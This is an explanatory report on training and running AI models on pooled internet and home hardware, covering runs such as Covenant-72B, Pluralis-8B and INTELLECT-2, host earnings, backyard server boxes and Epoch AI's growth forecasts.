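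*Covenant-72B* compares the finished model with two models of similar size trained in ordinary clusters, LLM360's K2 and Meta's Llama 2 70B, on benchmarks including MMLU, ARC-Challenge, HellaSwag and WinoGrande. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and ARC-Challenge covers school science. HellaSwag tests whether a model can choose the most sensible ending to a passage, and WinoGrande tests whether it can identify what an ambiguous word refers to.

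| | Covenant-72B before its final phase | Covenant-72B | K2 | Llama 2 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 1.09 trillion | 1.1 trillion | 1.4 trillion | 2 trillion |
| MMLU | 62.5% | 67.1% | 65.5% | 65.6% |
| ARC-Challenge | 56.4% | 56.8% | 53.8% | 57.4% |
| HellaSwag | 81.4% | 80.6% | 82.9% | 84.3% |
| WinoGrande | 75.7% | 75.9% | 76.4% | 80.4% |

Covenant-72B's lead on MMLU comes entirely from the final phase, in which the peers trained on 14.2 billion tokens of instructions, code, mathematics and other selected text, 1.3% of all the training tokens. Before that phase, the model was three points behind both other models.

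The three models differ in training data and recipe, so their scores cannot isolate the effect of pooling. Covenant AI's researchers concede this, and they suspect that these differences explain why their model did worse on some tests. The scores do show that a pool of strangers' servers can produce a competent model of this size. But Llama 2 dates from 2023, so a pooled model that matches it in 2026 is still far behind the best models.

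### How fast Covenant's links were

The reported exchange speed does not fit the reported bandwidth. Each peer sends one in 64 of its 72.7 billion values, or 1.14 billion. Each value takes 2 bits, plus 12 bits for its position, so a message is 15.9 gigabits, or 2 gigabytes, matching the 146-fold compression that *Covenant-72B* reports. With 20 contributors, each peer downloads 19 messages, or 38 gigabytes.

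Covenant AI reports an average of 70 seconds of communication per round, assuming that no peer exceeds 500 megabits per second down and 110 up. At those speeds, the upload alone would take 2.4 minutes and the download 10 minutes, or 8.5 minutes even with 17 contributors.

The 70 seconds would make sense if the limits were actually in megabytes per second. The upload would then take 18 seconds, and the download would take 64 seconds with 17 contributors or 76 with 20. If the two partly overlapped, the total would be close to 70 seconds.

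Sarfi and colleagues' test of an 8-billion-parameter model supports the same reading. It had 15 peers and the same stated bandwidth limits, and communication took 12 seconds. With Covenant-72B's compression settings, each message would be 0.22 gigabytes. Uploading it at 110 megabits per second would take 16 seconds, and downloading the other 14 messages at 500 megabits per second would take 49 seconds. If the limits were in megabytes per second, the upload would take 2 seconds and the downloads 6.

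It is unclear what connections the participants had. If the limits are in megabytes, they correspond to 4 Gbps down and 880 Mbps up, which is plausible because servers with eight B200s are normally in datacentres. If they are in megabits, utilisation by time would be about 62%, not 94.5%. Over median home lines, one round's download would take 47 minutes, more than twice as long as the training before it.

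### Pluralis-8B

Pluralis Research ran the most serious attempt so far to train on small machines, from 14 May to 23 June 2026. Its system, Agora, divides the model into seven consecutive stages, so a peer needs only one graphics card. The first stage (the head) and the last (the tail) have six layers each, and the five body stages have four each.

Several peers hold copies of the same stage, and 745 small programs called trainers send text through the stages, much as in SWARM. A trainer passes the activations from one peer to the next, so peers in different stages never communicate directly. Trainers don't need a graphics card, and Pluralis ran all of them.

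Two forms of compression made this possible over ordinary connections. In Agora, each layer can add to the activations in only about 51 of 5,120 directions, so a peer can send 51 numbers per token and the receiver can rebuild the activations exactly. This cuts the traffic 100-fold, but the restriction leaves the model with 8.6 billion trainable parameters instead of 12 billion. Peers that hold the same stage also average 5% of its parameters in the background every 20 steps, so each parameter is averaged once every 400 steps.

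Pluralis used only its own machines for the first 5,000 steps. Soon after it let the public join, the dashboard showed Pluralis supplying 92% of the computing power. People often quote that figure without its date, but the share fell as contributors filled the 60 places open to them.

Measurements that Avraham and colleagues took between steps 20,000 and 30,000 allow a later estimate. The pool then had a peak of 39,700 trillion 16-bit operations per second. Pluralis supplied all of the head and the tail, which made up 30% of that peak, and ran four of the roughly 15 peers in each body stage. If those four were about as fast as the others, Pluralis supplied 49% of the pool's compute and outsiders supplied the rest.

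Agora's peak of 39,700 trillion operations per second equals that of about 40 H100s. Agora trained at 63% of the efficiency of an ordinary H100 cluster, measured in tokens per peak FLOP. The pool therefore did the work of about 25 H100s, which would fit in three or four datacentre servers.

The training loss ended at 2.41 after 60,000 steps. Avraham and colleagues compared the first 27,000 steps with a run on a reliable cluster, which had a slightly lower loss. Both runs used the same compression and sparse averaging, so the comparison measures only the harm done by unreliable and uneven machines, not any harm from the compression.

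Pluralis also ended the run early, after 39% of the 154,900 steps in its learning-rate schedule. The full schedule would have gone through the 1.3-trillion-token dataset once.

Contributors' machines were unreliable, joining 669 times and leaving 607 times. Around step 40,000 a large group left at once, and the loss rose briefly before recovering within a few thousand steps. To limit the damage, Pluralis let only its own machines calculate the averages, because a contributor that disconnected partway through would have left part of the model unaveraged for everyone. In separate tests with a 1-billion-parameter model, training slowed noticeably when fewer than about 85% of the expected peers completed an averaging round, and it recovered once the failing peers were gone.

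Latency affected contributors' throughput more than bandwidth did. Contributors needed a download speed of at least 200 Mbps and a latency of at most 80 milliseconds. Above the minimum speed, they finished about 80 batches a minute regardless of bandwidth. Contributors in the lowest latency band finished 98 batches a minute, while those in the highest finished 58.

Without compression, the activations for one 4,096-token text take up 671 megabits. Compressing them 100-fold reduces this to 6.7 megabits, which takes 34 milliseconds to send over a 200 Mbps link and 7 milliseconds over a 1 Gbps link. The median contributor's latency was 28 milliseconds, and some had nearly three times that. Once a connection is reasonably fast, latency adds more delay than sending the data.

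Avraham and colleagues warn that latency alone does not explain the 40% gap. Half of the peers in the lowest latency band, and none in the highest, used the L40S, a datacentre card that processed more batches than any other type in the run, including cards with a higher peak speed.

The entry rule also hides the effect of bandwidth, because it excluded everyone whose connection was slow enough for bandwidth to matter. The median home line would need 118 milliseconds to upload the same activations. In Pluralis's simulations, more averaging rounds failed when contributors had 50 or 100 Mbps than when they had 200 Mbps. The finding that bandwidth hardly matters therefore applies only to contributors with connections much faster than the typical home's.

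Pluralis' *What is Agora?* lists two other public Pluralis models. Node0-7.5B trained on 36.6 billion tokens in September 2025. Pluralis-13B, a systems test a year later, trained on 62.4 billion tokens, and its peers sent activations directly to one another. *What is Agora?* reports that Pluralis-8B trained on 531.8 billion tokens, slightly more than Avraham and colleagues report.

### Orion-100B

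Orion-100B has the most parameters of these runs and by far the least training. Cruz's *Orion-100B* describes how the company Macrocosmos split the 100-billion-parameter model into 16 stages, with three copies of each. Each of the 48 peers was a single A100 chip, and Macrocosmos rented them in five datacentres in the United States. The median peer could upload at 856 Mbps and download at 1,322 Mbps. ResBM, the narrow-layer method, cut each set of activations from 140.6 megabytes to 2.2 megabytes.

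Macrocosmos trained Orion-100B on 1.1 billion tokens in about two days, then stopped the run to save money. By the Chinchilla rule, a model of this size needs about 2 trillion tokens, 1,800 times as many. At the pool's average of 9,000 tokens per second, that would take seven years, even without the pauses for synchronising. The run is therefore evidence that a pipeline of this length can run over the internet for two days, but it provides almost no evidence about the quality of a finished model.

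Cruz estimates that the pool trained at about 65% of the speed of the same chips in one place, rising to 82% in its best six hours. Peers took about ten inner steps, which lasted 100 minutes, and then spent 22 minutes uploading and merging their parameters. Cruz expects that taking 100 inner steps between merges would raise the share of time spent training from 82% to 98% without harming the model. Hewa Koneputugodage and colleagues' experiments give reason to doubt that the model would be unharmed, since their own model was already measurably worse when merging every 100 steps.

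He also argues for splitting the model on grounds of cost. A Covenant-72B peer costs about $50 an hour to rent, while the 16 chips that hold one copy of Orion-100B cost as little as $20 an hour, and a single participant can join for $1.25 an hour. Splitting the model lets in people who cannot afford a large server, but it does not make the compute cheaper. The Covenant peer's eight B200s have about 3.6 times the peak 16-bit speed of Orion's 16 A100s, so at these prices the older chips cost about 45% more for the same computing power.

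The experiment also provides little evidence about training on machines contributed by strangers, because Macrocosmos chose every machine and used only one type of chip. In June 2025, the company had launched an earlier run, open to everyone, to train a 15-billion-parameter model. It collapsed almost immediately under overload and attacks from participants. The company then spent most of the next year on a 1.5-billion-parameter test model.

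### Psyche and CrowdGPT

Psyche, a network run by the company Nous Research, coordinates its peers through a blockchain. Its first large pretraining run, Consilience, trained a 40-billion-parameter model on 1.2 trillion tokens, using about 2.9 × 10²³ FLOP, and accepted only approved participants. A version of the model scored 24.2% on MMLU when Covenant AI tested it, about what guessing among the four answers would give. INTELLECT-1, with a quarter of the parameters, scored 32.7%. Covenant AI is a rival of Nous Research, and the project was unfinished, but the result suggests that a run should not be judged by its FLOP alone.

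Nous Research's *Introducing Hermes 4.3* gives better evidence for the Psyche network. The company took an existing open model with 36 billion parameters and trained it further, once on an ordinary cluster and once on 24 Psyche nodes. The nodes processed 144,000 tokens per second in total and did all their communication while computing, so it added no delay. The model trained on Psyche did better than the cluster-trained one on a range of tests. The two runs used different training formulas, so the improvement may not be due to pooling, but the comparison rules out a large loss of quality. The experiment covered only the short training that follows pretraining, and the nodes were in datacentres.

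CrowdGPT, a newer project, had not produced a trained model by December 2026. Its page, *Crowd-v1*, describes a set of random starting parameters that participants are meant to download and train together. The page gives the size as both 502 million and 658 million parameters, and the listed layers add up to the larger number. At that size, the whole model would fit on most gaming graphics cards. The page recorded 712 downloads in a month, some possibly by people who never trained anything.

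### How much of the hardware was idle or at home

Pluralis counted 330 contributor machines over its whole run, with about 60 connected at a time, and kept its own machines in a datacentre. Each peer in the Covenant-72B run needed eight of NVIDIA's datacentre chips. Two claims in Fair Observer's opinion article *You Don't Need Data Centers to Win the AI Race* (2026) therefore don't hold up: that the Pluralis run used thousands of graphics cards, and that both runs took place "entirely outside a corporate data center".

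Pluralis-8B is the only large run in which home computers could have taken part. Gaming cards (the RTX 4090 and RTX 5090) made up about half of the contributors' machines in late May and 40% in late June. If contributors supplied half of the pool's compute, gaming cards supplied between a fifth and a quarter of the total, or at most the equivalent of ten H100s.

Many of those cards were probably not in homes either. Pluralis says its runs combine home computers with cloud machines and those of small operators who rent out graphics cards on marketplaces. Half of the contributors' machines had at least 504 gigabytes of RAM, while a gaming computer usually has 16 or 32. Judging by the number of arrivals, machines stayed for about three days on average, so they ran day and night.

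The rules of the run almost ensured this. A machine needed 80 gigabytes of ordinary memory and a graphics card with 24 gigabytes, which few gaming computers have. A new contributor also had to follow the run for 500 steps, to update its outdated copy of the shared model, before its work counted. At 49 seconds a step, that took almost seven hours, so a home computer that is free for six hours a day would never have finished.

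It is harder to tell whether the other chips would have stood idle. Nous Research's *Democratizing AI* presents Psyche as a way to use "underutilized hardware", but a participant who rents a server by the hour is renting from the same market as everyone else. Volunteers tried to join Pluralis-8B from 612 internet addresses, and 404 of those never got in, mostly because the run's 60 places were full. Even so, 612 addresses is a very small number compared with the 150 million computers on Steam.

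Macrocosmos has a separate project, Train at Home, that already accepts consumer hardware. Cruz says it could in theory train large models, but it needs more work before its speed and the quality of its models would be acceptable.

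## Running models on pooled home computers

Running a trained model suits home computers far better than pretraining does, because each user's request can be processed independently. If the model fits on one machine, a pool can send each request to any free peer. If a peer drops out, the pool loses only the answers that peer was generating.

NVIDIA offers a free program, PAIR (Personal AI Router), that pools the computers in one home. It finds the computers on the home network, sends each request to one that has the right model and isn't busy, and passes back the answer. In a demonstration, an AI agent split the job of sorting a household's inbox among five helpers. The job took 18 minutes on one laptop and 8 minutes 48 seconds on the same laptop with two other machines. The three machines differ in speed, so this comparison does not measure how well PAIR scales. PAIR also doesn't combine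 the machines' memory, so it can only run models that fit on a single machine.

### What fits on one home computer

Running a model takes memory roughly equal to its number of parameters times the bits stored for each, plus a few gigabytes for the conversation. The Qwen3.6 and Llama sizes below come from Tom's Hardware's *Reddit user pays $35 for a crypto mining rig* (2026). The Qwen3.8-27B size is an estimate that assumes the same bytes per parameter as the Llama file.

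| Model | Bits per parameter | Size | Smallest common graphics card that holds it |
|---|---|---|---|
| LFM2.5-8B-A1B | 8 | 9 GB | 12 GB |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 4 | about 16 GB | 24 GB |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 5.5 on average | 24 GB | 32 GB |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 8 | 36.9 GB | None |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 4 | 42.5 GB | None |

Many gaming cards have only 8 gigabytes of memory, enough for a model of about 8 billion parameters at 4 bits per parameter. A 16-gigabyte card can hold about 20 billion, and a 32-gigabyte RTX 5090 about 35 billion. DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion, is far too large for any of these cards.

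Mixture-of-experts models run fast on old hardware because generation speed depends mainly on how many parameters the card reads from memory for each token. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B uses only 3 billion of its 35 billion parameters per token. It generated more than 30 tokens a second on a cryptocurrency rig that its owner had bought for about $35, with nine graphics cards from around 2017. Tom's Hardware calculates that Llama 3.3 70B, which uses all its parameters for every token, could not exceed 4.5 tokens a second on the same rig.

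A computer can also run a model that is too big for its graphics card by offloading, which means keeping part of the model in ordinary memory and copying layers to the card when needed. The copying makes this slow. *Layer-wise CPU-GPU Scheduling for LLM Inference on Memory-Limited Consumer GPUs* (2026) describes a method in which the main processor computes some layers while others are being copied to the card. For a 30-billion-parameter model, this was 3.5 times as fast as a widely used offloading tool. Such improvements weaken the case for splitting a medium-sized model across several homes, since one home can now run it at a tolerable speed.

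### Splitting a model across homes

The speed of a split model depends on how long each token takes to pass through all the peers:

time per token = computing time + hops × (latency + message size / bandwidth)

Llama 3.3 70B at 4 bits could be split across four homes, each with a 16-gigabyte RTX 5080. Each card would hold 10.6 gigabytes of the model and read all of it for every token, which takes 11 milliseconds at the card's memory speed of 960 gigabytes per second. The message between homes is 8,192 numbers at 16 bits each, or 16 kilobytes, which the median home line uploads in 2.3 milliseconds. If latency is 20 milliseconds per hop, the computing, uploads and latency across four hops take about 133 milliseconds per token.

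| Four homes or machines | Time per token | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| 57 Mbps upload, 20 ms per hop | 133 ms | 7.5 |
| 1 Gbps upload, 20 ms per hop | 125 ms | 8.0 |
| 57 Mbps upload, 50 ms per hop | 253 ms | 3.9 |
| All in one house, 1 Gbps cable, 0.2 ms per hop | 46 ms | 22 |

Making uploads 17 times as fast saves only 8 milliseconds per token, while moving the machines into one house almost triples the generation speed. Larger models need more hops. DeepSeek-V3 at 4 bits would fill at least 21 of these cards, and 21 hops of 20 milliseconds each would limit it to 2.4 tokens a second, even before counting the time spent computing.

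About 12 users could share the chain without slowing one another down, because each card works on one user's token for only 11 of the 133 milliseconds. Each card has roughly 5 gigabytes left over, enough to store about 5,000 tokens of conversation for each user.

Bandwidth does matter while the model processes the question. The peers can handle all the question's tokens at once, but they must pass on the activations for every token. For 5,000 tokens that is 82 megabytes, or 11.5 seconds of uploading at the median speed. AI agents often send far longer inputs, and a request with 128,000 tokens would keep each home uploading for nearly five minutes. Splitting a model across homes therefore suits short questions better than agents.

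### Petals

The best-known system of this type is Petals, which volunteers have used to run large open models over the internet. In *Distributed Inference and Fine-tuning of Large Language Models Over The Internet*, Borzunov, Ryabinin and colleagues (2023) tested it under controlled network conditions and on volunteers' machines.

| Model and machines | Network | Tokens per second for each user |
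|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B on 3 T4 chips | 1 Gbps, round trip under 5 ms | 2.29 |
| Same | 100 Mbps, round trip under 5 ms | 2.29 |
| Same | 100 Mbps, round trip 100 ms | 1.57 |
| BLOOM 176B on 10 RTX 3090 cards, 10 users | 100 Mbps, round trip under 5 ms | 1.05 |
| Same | 100 Mbps, round trip 100 ms | 0.34 |
| BLOOM 176B on 14 mixed servers in Europe and North America | Real internet, 100–1,000 Mbps | 0.83 |

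The Llama 2 results closely match the formula. Cutting bandwidth tenfold made no difference, while the longer round trip added 200 milliseconds per token, exactly what four hops of 50 milliseconds would add. The BLOOM test with ten users slowed down much more than the hops alone would explain, probably because the users' requests also had to queue.

The real group generated 0.83 tokens a second, or about one word every second and a half. That was more than four times the theoretical maximum for offloading BLOOM on a single computer, 0.18 tokens a second. These are 2023 speeds on older cards, and they would have been painfully slow for chatting with a model.

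Researchers now use Petals mainly as a test bed and a baseline. *Optimizing Resource Allocation for Geographically-Distributed Inference by Large Language Models* (2025) used it to study which peers should hold which layers. *Distributed Generative Inference of LLM at Internet Scales with Multi-Dimensional Communication Optimization* (2026) presents BloomBee, a newer system with up to 1.76 times the throughput of earlier ones, including Petals, and up to 43% less delay. BloomBee compresses messages and uses speculative decoding, in which a small model guesses several tokens and the large one checks them in a single trip over the network. It is still meant for offline work, such as processing documents overnight, because internet latency is too high for conversation. *Pre-Compiled Pipeline Shards for Distributed LLM Inference on Intel AI PC Fleets* (2026) mentions another recent system, Parallax,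 which spreads models over consumer graphics cards in different places and cut the delay of the slowest 1% of requests by a factor of up to 2.6.

### Networks that pay owners

Commercial networks mostly avoid splitting models. Salad, the largest network in this section with a published count, has 60,000 daily active graphics cards and rents out people's machines from $0.02 an hour, according to Tom's Hardware. Two newer companies, Far Labs in Abu Dhabi and Evolving Edge in Austin, focus on small open models adapted to particular business tasks. In September 2026, Evolving Edge was in open beta, and Far Labs, which had begun registering computer owners in April, was weeks from launch.

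La Nación's *Proponen un "AirBnB de la IA" que alquila el tiempo ocioso* (2026) explains that both companies can divide a job that is too big for one machine. Evolving Edge uses Ray, open-source software that datacentres also use to distribute work. Far Labs wrote its own program, which splits a model among several computers and combines their partial results. Far Labs also promises latency of 100 milliseconds or less. That would be an acceptable delay before an answer starts, but if a split model took 100 milliseconds for each pass through the computers, it could generate only ten tokens a second.

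Microsoft has also considered paying owners. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Patent Proposes Paying Gamers to Let AI Train* (2026) describes a patent application for dividing AI training jobs into small tasks that home computers could do when their graphics cards are idle. Microsoft would track the work and award credits that owners might exchange for software, AI services or money. The company has not announced a product, launch date or rate of pay.

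### What a host earns

An RTX 4090 running constantly uses $40 to $50 of electricity a month, according to Tom's Hardware. The card draws up to 450 watts, or about 330 kilowatt-hours a month, so that estimate implies a price of 12 to 15 cents per kilowatt-hour. At 30 cents, which many European households pay, the cost would be about $100. The rest of the computer also uses power.

To cover that $40 to $50, the host must earn 5.5 to 6.8 cents for every hour the card works. Salad's starting price of 2 cents an hour would bring in less than $15 a month even if the card were rented continuously. An RTX 4090 should rent for more than the cheapest card on the network, but the network also takes a share of what the customer pays.

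Macs use much less electricity. Darkbloom is a network that sells their spare capacity, mostly through OpenRouter, a service that distributes requests among many providers. Tom's Hardware's *Firm that lets you rent out your idle Mac for AI inference* reported in October 2026 that the median of Darkbloom's top 50 hosts earned $159.86 a month, based on figures the network published. If such a Mac draws 100 watts, its electricity costs about $10 a month, leaving a profit of about $150. The typical host probably earned less.

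Those earnings may not last. The average price of Anthropic's tokens fell by 77% between May and October, and Darkbloom warned its hosts to expect lower revenue. If payouts fell in proportion, the $159.86 would shrink to $36.77, according to Tom's Hardware, leaving about $27 after electricity. OpenRouter has also begun to favour faster providers, which hurts hosts without Apple's most expensive chips.

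The price of renting a datacentre chip rose over roughly the same period. A researcher at Eigen Labs, which developed Darkbloom, explained that datacentres now get about 20 times as much output from a cluster as they did at the start of the year, so each token is cheaper even when an hour of chip time is not. Home computers do not improve in the same way, so hosts paid by the token risk earning less as token prices fall. Hosts who rent out their cards by the hour are somewhat better protected.

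### New servers in people's gardens

Some companies want to use homes' spare electricity instead of their idle chips. Span, a California company that makes electrical panels, is working with NVIDIA on XFRA, a box about the size of an air conditioner that stands outside a house. Each box contains 16 of NVIDIA's RTX Pro 6000 cards, according to pv magazine's *Span and Nvidia to develop AI data centers in your backyard* (2026). A panel measures how much electricity the household is using and gives the box what is left, up to 80 amps, or 19.2 kilowatts. A battery covers short peaks in demand.

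Unlike a pool of gaming computers, a box can run a large model without splitting it across the internet. Eight of the cards have 768 gigabytes of memory between them, enough for DeepSeek-V3 at one byte per parameter. But Span has to buy the cards, which a datacentre could have used, so XFRA adds places with electricity but doesn't make use of idle chips.

The project was at an early stage in 2026. CNBC's *Nvidia and PulteGroup are helping this startup put mini data centers* reported that PulteGroup, a large homebuilder, had a box in only one home so far. Span planned to install 100 boxes in newly built homes in the south-western United States in the third quarter, and more than a gigawatt of capacity a year from 2027. Span said 8,000 boxes would match a 100-megawatt datacentre at a fifth of the cost and in a sixth of the time. That is 12.5 kilowatts per box, so a gigawatt a year would mean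 80,000 homes a year.

In September 2026, the solar company Sunrun joined SPAN in a plan to build AI computing boxes into new housing developments, together with solar panels and batteries (Corbit, 2026, *Sunrun and SPAN Bring AI Compute Infrastructure to New Home Communities*).

Hosts would get the panel and battery free, along with cheap or free electricity and internet. An average American home uses a little over one kilowatt, about a tenth of what a 12.5-kilowatt server box uses. At 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, the box's electricity would cost nearly $1,400 a month and the family's about $130.

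Scientific American's *Could the next AI data center be attached to your house?* points out that it remains unclear whether neighbourhoods can supply that much power. Houses share transformers, as they do fibre, and utilities size them on the assumption that neighbours will not all draw their maximum power at once. If every house on a street had a box, the transformer might be unable to supply them all, even if each house's panel had spare capacity. BGR's *This Tech Startup Wants To Put A Mini Nvidia Data Center* also reports worries about theft, repairs and noise, though Span's liquid-cooled servers have no fans.

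### Privacy, cheating and failures

Encryption protects a question on its way to a stranger's computer, but that computer must decrypt the question to answer it. Even when the model is split across several computers, Borzunov and colleagues warn that the peers holding the first layers may be able to reconstruct the user's text. They advise anyone with sensitive data to use only trusted peers or set up a private group. Some datacentre chips can keep data hidden from the machine's owner, but gaming cards generally can't.

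The networks' safeguards mostly protect the host. Far Labs isolates each job from the rest of the host's computer, limits how much of the hardware the job can use, and lets the host pause it. Evolving Edge has published the source code of the program that hosts install, so anyone can check it for malicious behaviour. None of these measures stops a host from reading the customer's data.

A host can also cheat by running a smaller model than the customer paid for. Borzunov and colleagues suggest sending test requests that look like ordinary ones and banning any host that answers them wrongly. If 1% of requests were tests and every fake answer failed them, a host that faked all its answers would have less than a 1% chance of answering 500 requests undetected. Users can also send the same question to two groups of hosts and compare the answers, but this doubles the computation.

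When a model runs on one machine, the pool can handle a failure by sending the request to another peer. A model split across peers is much more fragile. An answer of 1,024 tokens that passes through four peers takes about 4,000 messages, and if one message in 1,000 fails, the chance that all of them arrive is about 2%. Each peer also stores part of the conversation, which is lost if the peer drops out.

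In Petals the user's computer therefore keeps a copy of everything it has sent to each group of layers. When a peer disappears, it sends the copy to another peer with the same layers, which rebuilds what was lost. Borzunov and colleagues tested this on a 7-billion-parameter model with simulated failures in one of every 1,000 messages. Petals generated 7.8 tokens a second, compared with 10.7 without failures. A conventional system that started again after each failure generated 0.5.

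### Writing rollouts for reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning gives a pool a steady supply of inference work, since peers can write rollouts separately and nobody is waiting for the answers.

Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues (2025), in *INTELLECT-2*, describe how Prime Intellect did this with a 32-billion-parameter model in 2025. Anyone with suitable hardware could contribute rollouts, while the company kept the training on its own cluster. One round went like this:

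1. The training cluster published the latest parameters, 62 gigabytes in all, and relay servers passed them on to the contributors.
2. Each contributor's machine received problems chosen by a formula, so it could not pick easy ones.
3. The machine wrote its answers, scored them, and uploaded them with a compact fingerprint of the model's internal activations, taken every 32 tokens.
4. A trusted validator processed a sample of the answers with the correct model and compared the fingerprints.
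5. The cluster trained on 4,096 accepted answers, 16 for each of 256 problems.

The fourth step took little time because the validator already had the whole answer and could process all its tokens at once, up to 100 times as fast as the contributor wrote them. The validator also checked that the answer ended naturally, since a contributor could save work by cutting answers short. A machine that failed the checks lost its place in the pool and paid a penalty.

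Sending out the parameters took 14 minutes on average, but this caused no delay because the cluster needed about 22 minutes to train on each batch, and contributors meanwhile generated answers with a version of the model two or more steps old. In a preliminary test on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, Jaghouar and colleagues found that using answers up to four steps out of date did no visible harm. Generating answers used about 4.5 times as much compute as training, so contributors did roughly four-fifths of the computation.

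The finished model was only slightly better at mathematics and programming than QwQ-32B, the open model it started from. Its score rose from 76.6% to 78.8% on the 2024 edition of AIME, an American school mathematics competition, and from 66.1% to 67.8% on a programming test. Its score for following instructions fell from 83.4% to 81.5%. QwQ-32B had already been through extensive reinforcement learning, which left little room for improvement. There was no equivalent run on centralised hardware to compare with, so it is unclear from these scores whether pooling made the model worse.

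Jaghouar and colleagues write that rollouts can run on consumer graphics cards, but the design of their own run excluded most of them. At 16 bits per parameter, the model needed 62 gigabytes of memory, nearly twice what an RTX 5090 has. Contributors could not shrink it to 4 bits, because the fingerprints would no longer have matched. Downloads averaged 590 Mbps. At the median home speed of 107 Mbps, each new version of the model would have taken 77 minutes to download, long enough for the cluster to train on three more batches.

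### Rollouts on Macs

In July 2026 Pluralis Research published a run that removed both obstacles, though with a much smaller model. In Miahi's *RL Post-Training on Macs*, 14 Macs in Paris, Zurich, Dublin and Toronto generated rollouts for LFM2.5-8B-A1B, while one B200 chip in a datacentre did the training. The model's 8.3 billion parameters take up 9 gigabytes at 8 bits each, so a laptop with 16 gigabytes of memory can take part.

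New parameters came out about every ten minutes, and the median home line would need 11 minutes to download all 9 gigabytes, so Pluralis sent only what had changed. The B200 stores each parameter precisely and changes it by a tiny amount at each step, but the Macs store a rounded version with only 256 possible values. Suppose two neighbouring values are 0.12 and 0.13. A parameter that rises from 0.1231 to 0.1234 still rounds to 0.12, so the Macs need no update until it passes 0.125. Typically 0.55% of the rounded parameters changed between versions. The median update was 82 megabytes, which takes six seconds at the median download speed, and it gave the Macs exactly the same parameters as a full download.

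A Mac that joins late needs a full copy of the model. Miahi reports that one Mac started without a copy and was working with the current model 124 seconds later, which requires a connection of about 580 Mbps, more than five times the median home speed.

Because of rounding, a Mac and the B200 calculate slightly different probabilities for the same token, and training can become unstable if the software treats the Mac's answers as if the B200 had generated them. When Miahi compared the two on the starting model, the probabilities differed by more than a fifth in relative terms for 6.5% of tokens, compared with 3.1% when the rollouts also came from the B200. For a third of that 6.5%, the two probabilities were less than 0.02 apart. Only 0.08% of all tokens differed by more than 0.2 in absolute terms, and the training software ignored those whenever learning from them would have widened the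 gap. It also discarded rollouts more than three versions old.

The model learned to answer biomedical questions by searching a collection of paper abstracts. Its success rate on new questions rose from 29% to 63%. Miahi concludes that the slow links had no notable effect, and the B200's short waits for data support this. But he compared the Macs with datacentre chips only on the starting model, so it is unknown how much, if at all, the rounding and delay reduced accuracy.

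The method works only for models that fit on one Mac, because every Mac holds the whole model. Thousands of Macs could join a larger run, but 14 were enough to keep one B200 busy, so every thousand Macs generating rollouts at this rate would need about 70 B200s in a datacentre to train on the rollouts.

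## Forecasts of how much compute a pool could gather

The largest pretraining run over the public internet so far used about 200 datacentre chips at a time. The size a pool could reach depends on how many hardware owners would join, which nobody can measure in advance. Forecasters therefore extrapolate from past growth and look at pools assembled for other purposes.

### Epoch AI's forecast

In December 2025 Epoch AI reported that the compute used in the largest internet training runs had grown 600,000-fold since 2020, or about 20-fold a year. The compute used in the largest training runs of any kind had recently been growing about 5-fold a year. The internet runs were still roughly 1,000 times smaller. They had used between 6 × 10²² and 6 × 10²³ FLOP, while xAI's Grok 4 had used about 5 × 10²⁶.

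If pools grow *a* times a year and the frontier grows *b* times a year, the gap *G* shrinks by a factor of *a*/*b* each year. Pools catch up after:

years = log(*G*) / log(*a*/*b*)

With a gap of 1,000 and growth rates of 20 and 5, catching up would take log(1,000) / log(4), or 5.0 years. Epoch AI gives five and a half years, which would fit a gap of about 2,000. The difference may come from rounding, since Grok 4 used about 1,700 times as much compute as Consilience, the largest internet run at the time. The difference matters a little because Epoch AI concludes that pools won't catch up this decade, and five years from December 2025 is the end of 2030.

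A pool that caught up in FLOP could still lag in quality. The extrapolation from the eight-peer experiments suggests that a pool of 10,000 peers needs six times the compute for the same result. If so, the gap to close is a factor of 6,000 rather than 1,000, which adds 1.3 years to the catch-up time.

Epoch AI does not expect bandwidth to stop this growth. INTELLECT-1 sent 8-bit numbers, and Epoch AI calculates that sending only a quarter of the values, at 4 bits each, would make it possible to train a model eight times larger over the same links, using about 64 times the compute. If the data needed to tell the receivers which values were sent is included, the model could be four times larger and use 16 times the compute. Overlapping the exchanges with computing would allow another fourfold increase in compute, for a total of about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, slightly more than DeepSeek-V3 used, over links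 that already existed in 2024.

Finding enough chips is the harder problem. Using the volunteer project Folding@home and the Bitcoin network as guides, Epoch AI estimated that today's pools could become 30 to 3,000 times larger. Combined with longer training runs, that would allow 50 to 5,000 times more compute per model. Epoch AI concluded that the fast growth could last another three to six years.

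That last step looks like a mistake. At 20 times a year, a 50-fold increase takes 1.3 years and a 5,000-fold increase takes 2.8. One gets three and six years only by using a growth rate of 4 times a year, which is the rate at which the gap narrows. The ceilings would also rise over time, because chips improve and companies make more of them. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that the computing power sold each quarter grows about 2.5 times a year. If the ceilings rose that fast too, pools would reach them in 1.9 to 4.1 years, still before the catch-up date. These figures, calculated from Epoch AI's own numbers, support its conclusion more strongly than the figures in its article do.

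### What happened in 2026

Pools did not keep to the trend of 20-fold growth a year, which would have produced a run of about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP by December. Covenant-72B, the largest internet run of 2026, used about 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP, only 1.7 times as much as Consilience. From INTELLECT-1 in late 2024 to Covenant-72B in March 2026, compute grew eightfold in about 16 months, or a little under five times a year. Frontier compute was growing about as fast, and pools would not catch up if both grew at the same rate.

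Decentralised training runs can look larger when measured by parameters than by compute. TAO Daily's *Macrocosmos’ Orion-100B Raises the Ceiling for Decentralized AI Training* called Orion-100B the largest decentralised run yet announced, ahead of Covenant-72B. Orion-100B has more parameters, but its training used nearly 700 times less compute.

With so few runs in the trend, it can jump again if one project raises enough money. Getting back to 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP would take about 12 times Covenant's hardware for the same three months, or roughly 2,400 B200 chips. At $50 an hour for eight chips, the rent would be about $32 million. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, estimated that the main start-ups in this field had raised about $145 million in total, enough to pay for one such run. The next twentyfold step would cost about $640 million at the same prices,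 more than four times that total. Paying contributors in a new cryptocurrency shifts the cost to whoever buys the coins.

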